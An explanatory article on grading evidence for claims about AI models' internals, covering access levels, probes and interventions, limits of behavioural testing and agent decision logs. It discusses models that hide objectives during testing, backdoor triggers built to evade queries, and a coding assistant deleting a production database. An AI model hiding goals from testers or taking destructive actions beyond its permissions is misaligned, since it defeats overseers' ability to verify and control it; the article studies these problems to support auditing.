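# Evidence levels for claims about the internals of AI models

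## What counts as a claim about a model's internals, and why evidence for it is graded

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as text, an image or a row of data, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Developers design the training process but do not write the resulting function themselves. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), developers in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. A model's internals are whatever lies between its input and its output. A claim about internals is a statement about that part of the model, such as that a credit model does not use an applicant's postcode or that a chatbot has no hidden objective. By contrast, "the model answered 95 of 100 test questions correctly" is a claim about outputs, and anyone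 with the questions and the answers can check it. Claims about internals are harder to check, and the people who rely on them often cannot look inside the model.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay fixed from one input to the next. Its activations are the values it computes on a particular input. The computation runs through a series of steps called layers, each with its own weights. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its result back in, so the stream is a running sum.

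As a toy example, suppose a lender's scoring model has a residual stream of just two numbers, where a real model has thousands. For one applicant the stream starts at (3, 1). The 3 stands for an income of 30,000, and the 1 means the applicant lives in a certain district (everyone else gets a 0). Layer 1 multiplies the first number by a weight of 1 and the second by a weight of −2, then adds the total, 1, to the first number, so the stream becomes (4, 1). Layer 2 multiplies the first number by a weight of 0.5 and adds the result, 2, to it, so the stream becomes (6, 1). The first number is the score, and the lender approves at 8 or above, so it refuses this applicant. For an applicant with the same income from outside the district, the first number would go from 3 to 6 to 9, and the lender would approve the loan.

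Each layer only adds to the stream, so the score of 6 is the sum of 3 from the input, 1 from layer 1 and 2 from layer 2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, gives the same identity for a transformer. Each transformer layer makes two additions, one from an attention module, which mostly moves information between positions in the text, and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position.

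h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

Here h_0 is the initial representation of the input and h_L is the stream after layer L. The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which the survey folds into the other terms by an approximation. Investigators can use the formula to ask how much a single component contributed to an output.

The toy example is simpler than a real language model in one respect: its numbers come with labels, whereas nobody assigns a position in a real model's residual stream to "district". Researchers often find that a single neuron responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property known as polysemanticity. They therefore look for features, which are patterns across many activations that track a concept and, when altered, change the behaviour associated with it. Finding a feature does not establish how the model represents the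 concept. For example, researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures may also be involved in refusal.

### Interpretability and explainability

Interpretability studies how a model computes, for example by working out that layer 1 takes off 2 points for the district and that layer 2 turns this into a loss of 3. Explainability tries to explain one decision in terms the refused applicant can follow and perhaps act on.

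Usage in the literature is looser than this. In *GFGE*, a paper on how explanation methods fit together, Zhong (2026) finds that some authors think a model with transparent workings explains its results by default, others think the implication runs the other way, and others use the two words interchangeably. Zhong defines explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account that makes an outcome understandable, and whether the account succeeds depends partly on what the recipient already knows. Sharkey and colleagues make a related distinction within interpretability research, using "mechanistic interpretability" only for work on how a model solves a general class of problems, not for work on why it made one particular decision.

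The lender could tell the refused applicant, "With an income of 40,000 you would have got the loan." This is true, because the stream would start at (4, 1) and the score would be 9. The applicant might find it useful, but it leaves out the district, which is the only reason a neighbour across the boundary got a loan on 30,000. An explanation can therefore be accurate as far as it goes and still be no evidence that the model ignores postcodes. It lacks faithfulness, which means how closely an explanation matches the computation that produced the output.

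### Who holds the model, and what the others can see

Claims about internals usually pass from one organisation to another. The developer trains the model and holds the weights and the training records. The deployer uses the model in a product or a decision process. If a bank buys its scoring model from a software firm, the firm is the developer and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both. An auditor examines the model or the developer's practices and reports a conclusion to people who cannot examine them directly. A regulator is a public authority that makes or enforces the rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a research proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies. In the lightest kind of audit it describes, the auditor still relies heavily on the company's "representations", which are formal statements by its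 staff that something is true.

The usual terms for what an outsider can see of an AI system come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Casper and colleagues took black-, grey- and white-box from security and software testing, and added outside-the-box for information about how developers built and deployed the system. Later proposals have adopted this research taxonomy.

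| Access | What the party can do | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Submit invented applicants and record their scores |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as token probabilities or selected activations | Read the stream after layer 1, without seeing the weights |
| White-box | Read and alter weights, activations and gradients, and train the model further | Find the −2, change it to 0 and rerun the applicant |
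| Outside-the-box | Read documents, code, training data and internal test results | Discover that the training data came from branches that refused most people in the district |

Gradients, in the third row, measure how much the output would change if an internal number changed slightly. They let an auditor search far more efficiently than by trial and error for inputs that make the model fail.

The first three of the four rows can be roughly ranked by how much access they give, but outside-the-box access does not fit in that ranking. In Casper and colleagues' tabulation, white-box access permits mechanistic interpretability and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) but no evaluation of the training data. An auditor may have all the weights without knowing where the data came from, or may have read every document without ever running the model. Grey-box access covers a wide range,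 up to what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, where a party can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy the parameters. Developers who fear theft have an obvious interest in that arrangement.

Researchers also draw the boundaries in different places. Casper and colleagues count sampling probabilities as grey-box information, while Brundage and colleagues list logits, the raw scores behind those probabilities, alongside "black-box" access in their lightest audit. An audit report is therefore more informative if it lists what the auditor had access to instead of giving only the label. It should also state how much time the auditor had. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels and treats the time allowed as separate from access to the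 model and information about it. The paper notes that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Two precedents for grading

A bank that cannot open the model has to take someone else's word for what is inside, and a bare "yes, we checked" gives it no way to judge the checking. Doctors have a similar problem with treatments that they cannot test themselves. Many of them rely on GRADE, a published method for rating how certain a body of evidence is: high, moderate, low or very low. According to Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, over 100 organisations have adopted it, the World Health Organization among them. Randomised trials start at high. Studies without randomisation start at low, because the people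 who received a treatment may have differed from the others to begin with. Reviewers then move the rating down for any of five reasons:

- risk of bias in the way researchers ran the studies
- inconsistent results from one study to another
- indirectness, where the studies measured something other than the thing in question
- imprecise estimates
- publication bias, where unfavourable results probably went unpublished

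They can also move it up. Under *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), evidence from sound non-randomised studies can rise one level if the treatment at least doubles or halves the risk, and two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold. In the paper's example, observational studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which is enough to raise the evidence from low to moderate.

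GRADE's most useful feature for claims about AI models is that it grades the evidence for a stated claim, so nobody can call a study or a method "high certainty" in general. Schünemann and colleagues reproduce a table on compression stockings for long flights, whose rows have different ratings although they come from a single review. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots in the deep veins, from nine studies with 2,637 participants, is rated high. The evidence that they reduce swelling is rated low, because the researchers used an unvalidated measure and the people measuring knew who had worn the stockings. Findings about a model's internals should be graded the same way, since one experiment may support one claim well and another hardly at all. Graded schemes for mechanistic findings are still research proposals and are not nearly as widely adopted as GRADE.

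Auditors instead grade how confident they are in their own conclusions. International auditing practice recognises two levels, which the *2009 Auditing Handbook A005 Glossary* (2009) defines by the risk that the auditor accepts. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, as in "In our opinion, the model makes no use of postcodes." A limited assurance engagement leaves a greater risk, and the conclusion takes a negative form, such as "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the model uses postcodes." An auditor who had examined little evidence could honestly write the second sentence. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets the rules for engagements outside ordinary financial audits. Brundage and colleagues take the two levels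 as a precedent for their four proposed AI Assurance Levels. They add that an auditor can conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### Access, evidence and assurance on separate scales

An access level grades how much of a model and its records a party may inspect. An evidence level grades how strongly the evidence supports a stated claim. An assurance level grades how confident an auditor is in an audit's conclusions. People easily confuse these three scales because more access tends to help with both evidence and assurance.

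Suppose the software firm gives an auditor full access to the model's weights and activations, including permission to alter both. To test the claim that the model uses the applicant's district, the auditor trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. The probe correctly identifies every applicant's district from the final residual stream. Despite the auditor's full access, this is weak evidence for the claim, because the district number stays in the stream whether or not any layer uses it. If layer 1's second weight were 0 instead of −2, the probe would do just as well, but no applicant's score would depend on the district.

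Barez and colleagues make the same point about probes on real models: a probe alone shows what information one can decode from the activations, and an intervention is needed to show that the information has an effect. A similar mistake occurs in medicine. Guyatt and colleagues recall several case-control studies in which pancreatic cancer was more common among people who drank more coffee. The cause was smoking, and smokers drank more coffee.

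With the same access, the auditor can do a better experiment by changing the district number from 1 to 0 before layer 1 and running the model again. With the weight of −2, the score rises from 6 to 9; with a weight of 0, it would be 9 both times. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the district, although only for one applicant. Barez and colleagues also warn that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a far weaker result than identifying the mechanism precisely.

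Limited access can still give good evidence for some claims. The bank, which can only send inputs and read scores, could submit the same applicant twice, once with each value for the district. If the scores were 6 and 9, that would be good evidence that the district affects this applicant's score, but no number of such queries would show which layer is responsible. Access therefore limits how strong the evidence can be, and the limit depends on the claim. We can call this limit the reachable level, the highest evidence level that a party can attain for a given claim with the access it has.

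Assurance also depends on the auditor's access and time. Suppose the auditor's intervention worked perfectly, but the firm supplied the copy of the model, and the auditor had only a week and no way to check that the bank runs the same version. The evidence about the copy is strong, but the auditor should have little confidence in any conclusion about the bank's lending. The auditor risks what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which is treating a part, or a simplified stand-in, as if it were enough to judge the whole. One of their examples is an audit of a test configuration that differs from the one in production. Their list of methods for more thorough audits includes a statistical signature of the model, which would let the auditor confirm that the model being examined is the one customers use.

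## Kinds of claim, and which of them outputs alone can support

The bank in the lending example might want to know how often its scoring model refuses people from the district, whether information about the district is still present in the stream, whether that information changes the score, how the model computes the score, or whether the model never uses postcodes. Each answer is a different kind of claim and needs different evidence.

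| Kind of claim | What it asserts | In the lending example | For a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | What the model outputs on some set of inputs | The model refuses 60% of applicants from the district | The model refuses harmful requests in 99% of cases |
| Representational | Which information the internals carry, and where | The second number in the stream tracks the district | Layer 12 encodes the variable |
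| Causal | That changing an internal part changes the output | Setting the district number to 0 raises the score | This component changes the answer |
| Mechanistic | How the parts together produce the output | Layer 1 takes off 2 points and layer 2 turns this into a loss of 3 | This is how the model computes the answer |
| Absence | That the model lacks some property | The model never uses the postcode | The model has no hidden objective |

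Outputs settle behavioural claims directly, but only for the tested inputs or the population the testers drew them from. They can also show that an input matters, as the bank's paired queries do, but not which layer is responsible. Absence claims are hard to prove because they cover every input. One decision that depends on the postcode refutes "the model never uses the postcode", but no number of decisions made without it will prove the claim.

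### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The "causal ladder" of computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Association concerns what goes together in observed data, intervention concerns what happens when somebody changes something, and a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher level. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to research on model internals, with the running example of a model that refuses some harmful prompts and complies with others.

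| Level | What the researcher finds | What this supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The activations at one layer predict whether the model will refuse | One can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will hold against new ways of evading safeguards |
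| Counterfactual | On one prompt that drew a harmful answer, a certain change in the activations would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked in this one run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Some kinds of claim in the lending example belong to one level of the ladder, while others can belong to several. A refusal rate is an association between inputs and outputs. A causal claim about a component needs an intervention. Mechanistic claims usually reach the counterfactual level, because "this is how the model computes it" implies that the part was necessary and that nothing else would have taken its place. "Layer 12 encodes the variable" could mean that the model relies on the variable there, or only that a probe can read it. An absence claim can be at any level, but it always covers cases that nobody has examined.

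Tests of necessity can miss a component that produces a behaviour, because another component may take over when the first is altered. Suppose the lender's model had a backup layer that took off 3 points for the district whenever layer 1 had not already done so. An auditor who changed layer 1's weight from −2 to 0 would see the score stay at 6 and might conclude that layer 1 does not penalise the district. But in the unaltered model, layer 1 applies the whole penalty. Joshi and colleagues raise a corresponding problem with positive results. Activation patching, which replaces some activations with others and reruns the model, can show that a set of components is enough to shift the behaviour, but other pathways may be enough too.

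Counterfactual claims about a toy model are easy to check, since the auditor can rerun the model on the refused applicant with the district removed. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about large models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, since someone must first specify what stays fixed while one activation changes. They leave open when patching a language model gives the counterfactual answer.

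### How published claims compare with their methods

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of whether the wording of published claims matches the methods behind them. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 read 50 papers on model internals from 2021 to 2026 and extracted 186 claims. For each claim, it recorded the level of evidence the method could reach and the level the wording implied. A linear probe counted as association and activation patching as intervention. Verbs such as "encodes" and "computes" counted as counterfactual claims. So did the phrase "the circuit", because "the" suggests that there is only one.

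One claim rested on conceptual analysis and had no method to grade. Of the other 185 claims, 99 (53.5%) were worded more strongly than their method could support. Of these, 76 were one level too strong, typically because a paper described a patching result as "the circuit", and 23 were two levels too strong, typically because a paper described a probe result as "the model encodes X". Lack of space does not explain this, since the share was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere. Papers on circuit discovery, which look for the sub-network behind a behaviour, overstated 64% of their claims on average, compared with 35% for papers on practical applications.

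These percentages depend heavily on the coding. The coder ignored hedges, grading "may encode" the same as "encodes." Joshi and colleagues found that the overall share falls to 47.0% if 12 claims that rest only on a definite article or a conventional verb count as acceptable. Their paper is also inconsistent about its most important verb. The coder's instructions place "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but the checklist for researchers places "X encodes Y" at association. By the checklist, a probe result described with "encodes" would show no gap.

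Seven language models then coded the same claims with identical instructions, and the share with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Opus 4.5 found 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt, without the tools and human oversight it had the first time. The models' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording. The second score fell below the 0.6 threshold that the researchers had set in advance. The models may also share errors, because they learned from overlapping text. Joshi and colleagues chose the papers without formal stratification, and they ask readers not to take the rate as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable. Still, every coder found a gap in at least a third of claims, so an auditor cannot infer from the verb in an abstract what kind of experiment was done.

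### Validation is not identification

An experiment can be at the right level of the ladder and still be consistent with several explanations. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, separate two tasks that papers on model internals often merge. Validation is checking whether the proposed explanation fits the results, for example whether the output changed as predicted after an intervention. Identification is showing why the results support only this explanation, which always requires assumptions, such as that the intervention did not activate a parallel pathway.

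In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues patched the direction in activation space that appeared to carry a known feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. They then activated a direction at right angles to it, within the same subspace, and got the same change. The first result validated the proposed direction but did not identify it, because a different direction would have passed the same test.

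In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One program for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The two programs always give the same answers, but their intermediate steps are different.

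The network was small enough for the researchers to try every candidate sub-network. Many of them reproduced XOR without error, and each allowed several consistent interpretations of what its neurons represented. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms by setting an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the matching change in the network, and checking whether the outputs agreed. Both algorithms got perfect scores, each at several places in the network. A researcher who had stopped at the first success would have reported a single mechanism with perfect test scores. The networks studied were tiny and computed simple logical functions. A large model has far more sub-networks to choose from, though a richer task also constrains the explanation more.

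Méloux and colleagues consider the argument that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict or control the model. This is right for many causal claims. An engineer who wants to make the model refuse needs only one intervention that works. Uniqueness matters more to an auditor who has disabled a pathway that carries the postcode and wants to report that the model no longer uses the postcode. If a second pathway also carries it to the output, the report is false.

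Representational claims have the same weakness. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish, where it must choose a gender, and a neuron whose activation makes the choice masculine. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be tracking either property. If it tracks profession, the model infers a person's gender from their job, which would be a bias. If it tracks gender, the model expresses what the text has already given. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish these possibilities, so the researcher needs sentences with only one of the two properties, such as sentences about female doctors.

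Lin and Liu first had a single coder check whether ten papers from four lines of research stated their identification assumptions. None had a section on these assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them. Five papers offered a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the claim, and three more added caveats but still did not separate them clearly. The two that separated them clearly were both critiques of existing methods.

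Two human coders then rated 30 papers. Between 19 and 26 of these used a validation score in place of an identification argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. None had a dedicated section on assumptions, but the coders had read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where no such section could appear. The ten papers are better evidence on that point because their main texts were searched. Agreement between the coders was also low. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substituted a validation score. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and do not claim to have measured how common the problem is.

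One proposal is that a paper making a causal claim should say so in the abstract, name its identification strategy, list its assumptions, test or stress-test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. An auditor's report on a model could follow the same rule.

### Why a clean test record cannot establish an absence

In their position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) match four types of claim with the evidence that suits them. Their ratings are based on judgement, not an experiment.

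| Type of claim | Behavioural evidence | Mechanistic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on bias or on robustness | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Presence of a capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Absence of a hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| Absence of deception | Insufficient | Needed |

The table has no row for the absence of a capability, such as "the model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon". One successful demonstration can show that a model is able to do something, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt. Elsewhere in the paper, Seth and Sankarapu include limits on catastrophic capability among the claims that behavioural tests cannot verify. They think mechanistic methods are needed but not yet mature enough to verify these claims on their own. They also argue that regulation assumes outside verifiers have more access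 than they do, a mismatch they call the audit gap.

The two "insufficient" ratings rest on a simple thought. A model that hides an objective whenever somebody tests it leaves the same record as a model without one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem with three premises:

1. Testing is finite. The testers observe the model on a limited set of interactions.
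2. The model's behaviour can depend on clues that correlate with testing, such as the format of a prompt. The model does not have to recognise a test as a test.
3. At least two possible models behave identically throughout the tested interactions and differently somewhere else.

These two models therefore produce every possible test record with the same probability, so any rule that passes or fails a model based on its record is equally likely to pass either one. If only one of them has a hidden objective, testers cannot tell from the record which model they have, and running more tests of the same kind does not help.

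Nobody disputes the first premise. The proof doesn't strictly need the second, since two models that differ only on untested inputs already have the same test record. But the second premise makes the problem worse, because it allows a model to treat the same request differently in a test and in real use. The theorem depends almost entirely on the third premise. Santos-Grueiro defends it by arguing that the possible models are so varied that no finite set of observations can identify just one, and describes the theorem as conditional rather than as a universal impossibility result.

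The theorem also doesn't determine how likely a model is to have a hidden objective. Suppose that, of 100 models a company might have trained, 90 are sound, 9 misbehave openly and 1 misbehaves only outside tests. Thorough testing eliminates the 9, so a model that passes has a 90 in 91 chance of being sound, or 98.9%, up from 90%. But the odds between the sound models and the hidden one are 90 to 1 both before and after the tests. Any reason to think the hidden case is rarer than that has to come from outside the test record, for instance from how the company trained the model.

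### What 3,000 clean tests show

Even if a model hides nothing, testing that finds no failures can only put an upper bound on its failure rate. If the model fails on a fraction p of inputs and testers draw n inputs at random, the probability that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. With n = 3,000 and p = 0.1%, this is about 5%, and it would be lower if p were higher. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 inputs can therefore report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%.

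Drug researchers use a shortcut for the same calculation, the "rule of three". If none of n patients suffers a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The review *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that zero events do not show that a drug doesn't cause the effect, and that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The limit is also not an estimate of the probability, and another review, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, notes that the rule can make a side effect that never appeared in trials seem more frequent than it is.

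Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many random tests it takes to find a rare trigger, an input that sets off the unwanted behaviour. If triggers make up a fraction ε of the test inputs, ln(1/η)/ε tests are enough to hit one with probability 1 − η. For a 95% chance of detection, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, which is the 3 in the rule of three.

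| Share of test inputs that are triggers | Chance that 3,000 random tests include one | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2,996 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0003% | about 3 billion |

In the last row, a model with the trigger has a 99.9997% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and a model without it is certain to pass them. Passing every test is therefore only very weak evidence that a model has no trigger.

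The bound of 0.1% also applies only to the distribution from which the testers drew their inputs. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in testing and then goes to an owner who drives in snow on nearly every trip. Even if the car has no hidden behavior, the test record provides little evidence about that owner's risk.

Srivastava puts a number on how badly an estimate can go wrong. Let δ be the share of triggers in real use, ε their share in testing, and L the difference between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For m random tests, any method of estimating the real-world risk has, in the worst case, an expected error of at least

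(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

If half of real inputs are triggers (δ = 0.5), L is 1 and ε is one in a billion, then whatever formula the testers use, there is a model for which they will be wrong by at least 0.125 (12.5 percentage points) on average after 3,000 tests.

Skilled testers use earlier answers to search where they expect trouble, rather than picking inputs at random. Srivastava shows that this need not help if the triggers are scattered through the possible inputs as if by chance. Each new query then has the same probability ε of hitting a trigger, so m queries have a probability of at most mε of finding one. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, one can also construct a model whose trigger works like a password, which no tester with realistic computing power could find by querying.

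These results are about the worst models one could build. Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. Real triggers often have some structure, such as a topic or language, and testers who guess it can find the triggers much faster than the table suggests.

### Better elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out behaviour that a model would not show by default, for example through persistent prompting or further training. These methods are improving, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that evaluators at Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, got better results from deeper access to a model. But they argue that stronger elicitation still does not verify that a property is absent, because a model that suppresses the property throughout the stronger tests would show no sign of it.

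Better elicitation enlarges the set of tested interactions, but the set remains finite, so some pair of models that differ in a hidden property will still agree on all of it. Outputs alone therefore cannot prove that a model lacks the property. Better elicitation may still be a reason to worry less, because the model must suppress the property under harder conditions, and fewer models may be able to do so.

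Suppose an elicitation method exposes the hidden objective in 80 of 100 models in which researchers planted one, and never raises a false alarm. If an auditor starts with a 1% suspicion that a new model has a hidden objective, a clean result lowers it to about 0.2%. This is evidence that the model has no hidden objective, but not proof, and it depends on the assumption that naturally occurring objectives are as easy to find as planted ones, which is difficult to check.

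Testers can also attack the second premise by making tests resemble real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how differently a model can behave in the two settings:

V ≤ √(2I).

Here V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any action between testing and use, and I is the information, in nats, that the model's observations carry about which setting it is in. A clue that reveals the setting with certainty carries about 0.69 nats. If testers could get I down to 0.005, the probability of any action could be at most 10 percentage points higher in use than in testing. That might be reassuring for everyday faults. To get the difference down to 0.1 percentage points, testers would need to reduce I to 0.0000005 and have a trustworthy way to measure it.

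### Bounds on tested conduct

Many decisions do not require proof of absence. Aviation and medical regulators act on probabilistic bounds, and supporters of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use) want to treat AI the same way. Santos-Grueiro agrees that behavioural tests can find failures, measure robustness to known disturbances and bound a model's conduct within the tested conditions. Seth and Sankarapu accept such bounds for properties, such as bias, that testers can break down into measurable parts. They reject the comparison with aviation for hidden objectives, because engineers know the main ways an aircraft fails and physics limits the conditions it can meet.

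Whether a bound is good enough depends on how the model will be used. Suppose the bank tests the model on 3,000 applications chosen at random from last year's, finds no errors, and expects 100,000 similar applications next year. The bound allows for about 100 errors among them. If applicants can appeal, the bank may reasonably accept that without knowing anything about the model's internals. But the same test record would be poor support for a model that strangers can query freely, if a single failure could cause a disaster. Attackers choose their inputs, so triggers can be more common in use than in the test, and a bound on the average failure rate does not limit the worst case.

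Seth and Sankarapu say it would help change their minds if, within two or three years, behavioural evaluations routinely caught hidden objectives before release without mechanistic evidence. For now, they want legal texts to distinguish measurable properties from absences, such as the absence of hidden objectives, and they propose adding mechanistic evidence to existing voluntary testing. The bank can apply the same distinction to its own reports. Its records can support the claim "we found no errors in 3,000 applications drawn at random from last year's", but not "the model contains no hidden rule".

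## Logs, documents and explanations: evidence that leaves the model closed

Besides test records, a bank can collect other evidence about its scoring model without examining the model's weights or activations. Its own systems can log each decision, the software firm can supply documents about the model, and other software can generate an explanation for each refusal. These are all artifacts that one party can hand over and another can check. A good log shows what the system did on a particular occasion, and a document shows what the developer is willing to state about the model. An explanation offers reasons for the model's decision, and is usually the hardest of these to check.

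### What a log lets a reviewer reconstruct

Suppose the bank has an AI agent handle loan applications. An agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal in several steps, using software tools. This one reads the application, looks up the bank's lending policy, sends the applicant's details to the scoring model and drafts a letter for an employee to approve. The log of these steps is an execution trace. According to *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026), a raw trace contains the agent's actions, its tool calls and their results, along with details such as timestamps and intermediate states.

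If a refused applicant complains six months later, the reviewer's conclusions depend on which fields the bank kept.

| Field in the log | What it tells the reviewer | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which model wrote the letter | The reviewer may test a newer model that behaves differently |
| Full prompt, including the bank's standing instructions | What the bank asked the model to do | A refusal that followed an instruction looks like the model's own error |
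| Retrieved text | Which lending policy the model had in front of it | Nobody can tell an outdated policy from a misread one |
| Tool calls and results | What went to the scoring model and what came back | Nobody can tell a wrong score from a misreported one |
| Approvals | Who authorised the letter, and on what information | Responsibility is unclear |
| State afterwards | Whether the letter went out and the bank's records changed | The reviewer knows only that the agent tried to act |

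With these fields, the reviewer can replay the decision. They load the recorded model version and run it with the recorded prompt, settings and seed (the number that fixes the random choices a language model makes when it picks words). Each time the model calls a tool, they return the recorded result, because the live tool's output may have changed. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of replay among the practical checks on an agent's behaviour.

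If the replay produces the same letter, the log is consistent with the model that supposedly produced it. If the letter differs, the log may still be genuine, because small rounding differences between computers can change a model's choice of words. A matching log could also be fake, since someone with the model could run it on invented inputs and log a decision that the bank never took. The reviewer therefore also needs some protection against tampering, such as copies that an outside party received at the time.

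The reviewer can also change one field, such as the applicant's district, and replay the case with everything else held fixed. If the letter becomes an approval, the district affected this decision. The bank could make the same paired comparison by querying the scoring model directly, but the reviewer makes it on the real case.

None of this shows how the model arrived at its output. In the toy scoring model, layer 1 takes off 2 points for the district and layer 2 increases the loss to 3. A second model could ignore the district in layer 1 and take off all 3 points in layer 2. Both models would give the refused applicant a score of 6, and their scores would match for every other applicant. Their log entries would be identical, and replaying either model's log on the other would reproduce it exactly.

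### Explanations of a trace

A long trace is hard to read, but software can summarise it. The method of Vineis and colleagues breaks the agent's task into small requirements, such as "the applicant's income is verified". At each step it records whether the agent acts as if the requirement has been met, whether the agent's own notes support this, and whether anything returned by a tool supports it. These three yes-or-no answers have eight possible combinations, four of which count as mismatches between behaviour and evidence. For example, it would be a mismatch if the agent requested a score although nothing in the trace supported the applicant's stated income.

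If the agent had written "income verified" in its notes without looking at a payslip, the method would class the requirement as "self grounded" and treat it as consistent. An auditor of the bank would probably want to see those cases too. Vineis and colleagues say that their method doesn't check whether the agent's final answer is correct. People and language models rated the method's explanations as more faithful than those from a language model simply asked to explain the trace. Here "faithful" means true to the trace, and an explanation can match every logged step without matching the computation inside the model.

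Traces are useful for locating failures. Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model read traces from two agent benchmarks and mark which of several rules of good conduct each run had broken, without knowing whether the run had succeeded. Failed runs were 2.7 times as likely as successful ones to show inconsistent state tracking, where the agent loses track of what it has already done or learned. Runs with this fault had a 49% lower probability of success. Both figures are associations and do not show that better state tracking would make those runs succeed, because a difficult task could cause both the confusion and the failure.

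### Grading logs: the Decision Evidence Maturity Model

How much a log must contain depends on the question it is used to answer. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a method for grading the records of an agent's decisions one property at a time. The method is an independent researcher's proposal, not a published standard. It is meant to counter what Solozobov calls the container fallacy, the inference that a log can answer an auditor's question because the log exists. For example, a firewall that screens an agent's tool calls logs that it let a command through, but not what the command did to the database.

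The method covers eight properties of a decision:

- actor identity: who or what acted
- principal authority: on whose authority
- action boundary: what the agent was able and allowed to do
- policy basis: which rule applied
- decision basis: the reasoning behind the decision
- data and resource touch: what data and systems the agent used
- lifecycle context, which the accompanying software reads as the state after the action
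- verification strength, which the software reads as the recorded output action

The reviewer gives each property one of five verdicts. "Fully fillable" means that the records contain the answer, and it scores 1. "Partially fillable" scores 0.5 by default. "Structurally unfillable" means that the records cannot supply the answer, and it scores 0. "Opaque" is for reasoning inside a model and scores 1, for reasons explained below. "Conflicting" means that two records disagree, but the software cannot yet give this verdict. The software merges the first two properties in the list, so a decision's completeness is its average score over seven properties.

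In July 2025, a coding assistant made by the company Replit deleted a production database. The public record shows who acted and what the assistant did (1 point each). It gives partial information about the inputs and the state afterwards (0.5 each), and nothing about the policy that applied or the assistant's permissions (0 each). The reasoning is opaque (1 point). Completeness is therefore

(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 7 = 57.1%.

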